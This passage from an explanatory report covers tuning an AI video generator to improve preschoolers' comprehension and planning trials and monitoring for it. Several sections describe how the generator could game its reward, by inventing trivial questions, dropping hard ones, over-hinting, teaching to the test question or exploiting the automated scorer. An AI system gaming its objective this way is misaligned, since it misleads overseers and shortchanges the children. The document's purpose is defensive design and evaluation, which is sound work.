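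| PIVOT (Ma and colleagues) | Students of science and mathematics | AI judges and instructors |
| CourseBlueprint (Islam and colleagues) | Undergraduates | AI judges and counts of features in the text |
| Talking Elinor (Xu and colleagues) | Preschool and early elementary children | 246 children aged about 3½ to 7½ |

Only the last was tested on young children, and it used human-made episodes with AI added for the conversation. No published trial with children under six appears to have tested a video generator tuned for comprehension.

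### How a generator could game this objective

The simplest way to inflate *C* is to ask easy questions. Subtracting what children already know removes the reward for questions they could answer before the video, such as one about a single duck, but the generator can still invent trivial facts. No child knows before the video that the duck's hat is green, and nearly every child knows it afterward, so a question about the hat would raise *C* by almost 100 points. People who don't work on the generator should therefore write the learning goals and the questions.

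They should include some hard ones. *Children's Learning and Engagement with Conversational Agents* reports that much of the advantage of the listening Elinor was linked to children's greater willingness to answer questions that asked them to predict, infer or explain. A generator rewarded for correct answers would learn to drop exactly those questions. (This link comes from a statistical model, so it doesn't establish that the hard questions caused the learning.)

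Hints can also raise the score. In Xu's experiment, children answered 45 percent of Elinor's questions correctly at first and 54 percent after her hints. The hints are good teaching, but a generator could keep hinting until only one answer was left. The reward should count only the first answer or give less credit after a hint. On most questions, the test after each episode gave less credit for answers given with help, with two points for an unaided answer and one for picking the right answer from three choices.

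The objective should also count silence as a wrong answer, as Xu and colleagues did when they scored accuracy during the episodes. Otherwise a generator could raise its average by discouraging unsure children from answering. For the same reason, the results should include children who leave halfway through.

A generator can also teach children the answer to a test question instead of the skill it measures. If the question is "How many ducks?", the narrator can say "Four! Remember, four!" just before the question appears. The child then taps four but has only learned to repeat a word. A task with three spoons would reveal this.

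Even good questions can ruin a story by interrupting it. Suppose the video freezes just as the three bears open their door, so that a squirrel can ask how many bowls are on the table. Each interruption might add a little comprehension, but the formula has no term for whether children enjoy the story. Elinor asked roughly one question a minute, which at least some children tolerated well. A company could limit the number of questions, leave some videos without any, and require that children enjoy the tuned version at least as much as the original.

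### Planning the trial

A company that has tuned its generator should compare it with the same generator before tuning. Both versions make a video of the same lesson at the same length, and the company randomly assigns each child to watch one. Comparing the new video with last year's cartoon would mix the effect of the objective with the effects of everything else that changed.

The trial must use children who weren't in the earlier tests. Suppose a company makes 12 versions of a song, tests each on 20 children, and keeps the one that scores highest. Even if all 12 are equally good, the winner will by chance appear, on average, about 0.36 standard deviations better than it really is, which is more than the improvement the company hopes to find.

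The main test should be a held-out transfer task, meaning one that the generator has never been rewarded for. *Sesame Street*'s makers also tested learning as well as attention. An examiner who doesn't know which version a child saw could ask the child to put four spoons on the table, ideally the next day. The company should replace the tasks after each trial, since anyone tuning the generator will soon know what they are. A smaller group that watches neither version would show how many children can already do the tasks.

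The number of children needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. With *d* at 0.3, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or 174.2, so the trial needs about 175 children per group, or 350 in all.

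A difference of 0.3 means that the average child given the tuned video would do better than about 62 percent of those given the untuned one. That is a reasonable hope, since Kim, Gilbert and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.31 when they combined 36 studies of educational apps for children from preschool to third grade. But the untuned video may teach something too, which would make the difference smaller. The trial would need about 613 children per group to detect a difference of 0.16, the amount that Elinor's real replies added over scripted ones.

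Of the 267 children who began Xu's study, 21 dropped out. At that rate, a company should recruit about 190 children per group to end up with 175. Testing children's general knowledge before the video can reduce the number needed. In Xu's study, scores on such a test had a correlation of 0.76 with final scores. If the correlation were as high in the new trial, adjusting for the earlier scores would reduce the number needed to 1 − 0.76², or about 42 percent, of 175, which is 74 children per group. It would be unwise to count on this reduction with an untried test.

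If the trial finds no difference, the company shouldn't report that the two versions teach equally well. With 175 children per group, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations either way, so a small benefit or a small loss would still be possible.

### When to stop the trial

Before the first child watches anything, the company should write the rules for stopping the trial and give someone outside the company the power to apply them. The trial should stop at once if a child gets hurt copying something in the video, or if a version is found to teach something false or dangerous. If fewer than 80 percent of sessions end calmly, the company should pause the trial and find out why.

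The trial also needs a stopping rule based on learning. Halfway through, with about 88 children per group, an independent statistician could compare the transfer scores and end the trial if the tuned group is behind by 0.3 standard deviations or more. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large against the tuned group would occur by chance about 2 times in 100.

Stopping early because the results look good is more dangerous. If a company checks the results five times during a trial and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5 percent significance test, its risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises to about 14 percent. One planned check for harm is enough for a trial of this size.

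### What to watch after release

A generator that passes its trial can still change with later updates, so the company should record the average shot length, loudness and motion of every version. Suppose the average shot goes from 8 seconds to 7.4, 6.8 and 6.2 over three updates. Every version stays under a cap of ten cuts a minute, but the cutting keeps getting faster. The company could then test whether children learn as much from a version with the new script and the old shot length, to find out whether the faster cutting adds anything to the lesson.

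Other changes deserve the same suspicion.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Looking rises while comprehension stays flat | More salience | Compare motion, sound and cuts with the old version |
| Tablet answers improve but transfer doesn't | Easy questions, or teaching to the probe | Have an outsider write new tasks |
| Scores rise while more children leave early | The video is losing children who find it hard | Count everyone who started |
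| More sessions reach the time limit, and fewer end calmly | Stopping has become harder | Look for hooks near the end |
| Comprehension rises while enjoyment falls | Too many questions | Test a version with fewer |
| Software scores rise but children's don't | The generator is exploiting the scorer | Have people watch the highest-scoring videos |

The first sign is the easiest to miss because most people in the company see rising attention as good news. Whoever monitors these measures should be able to restore the previous version without asking the team whose numbers will fall.
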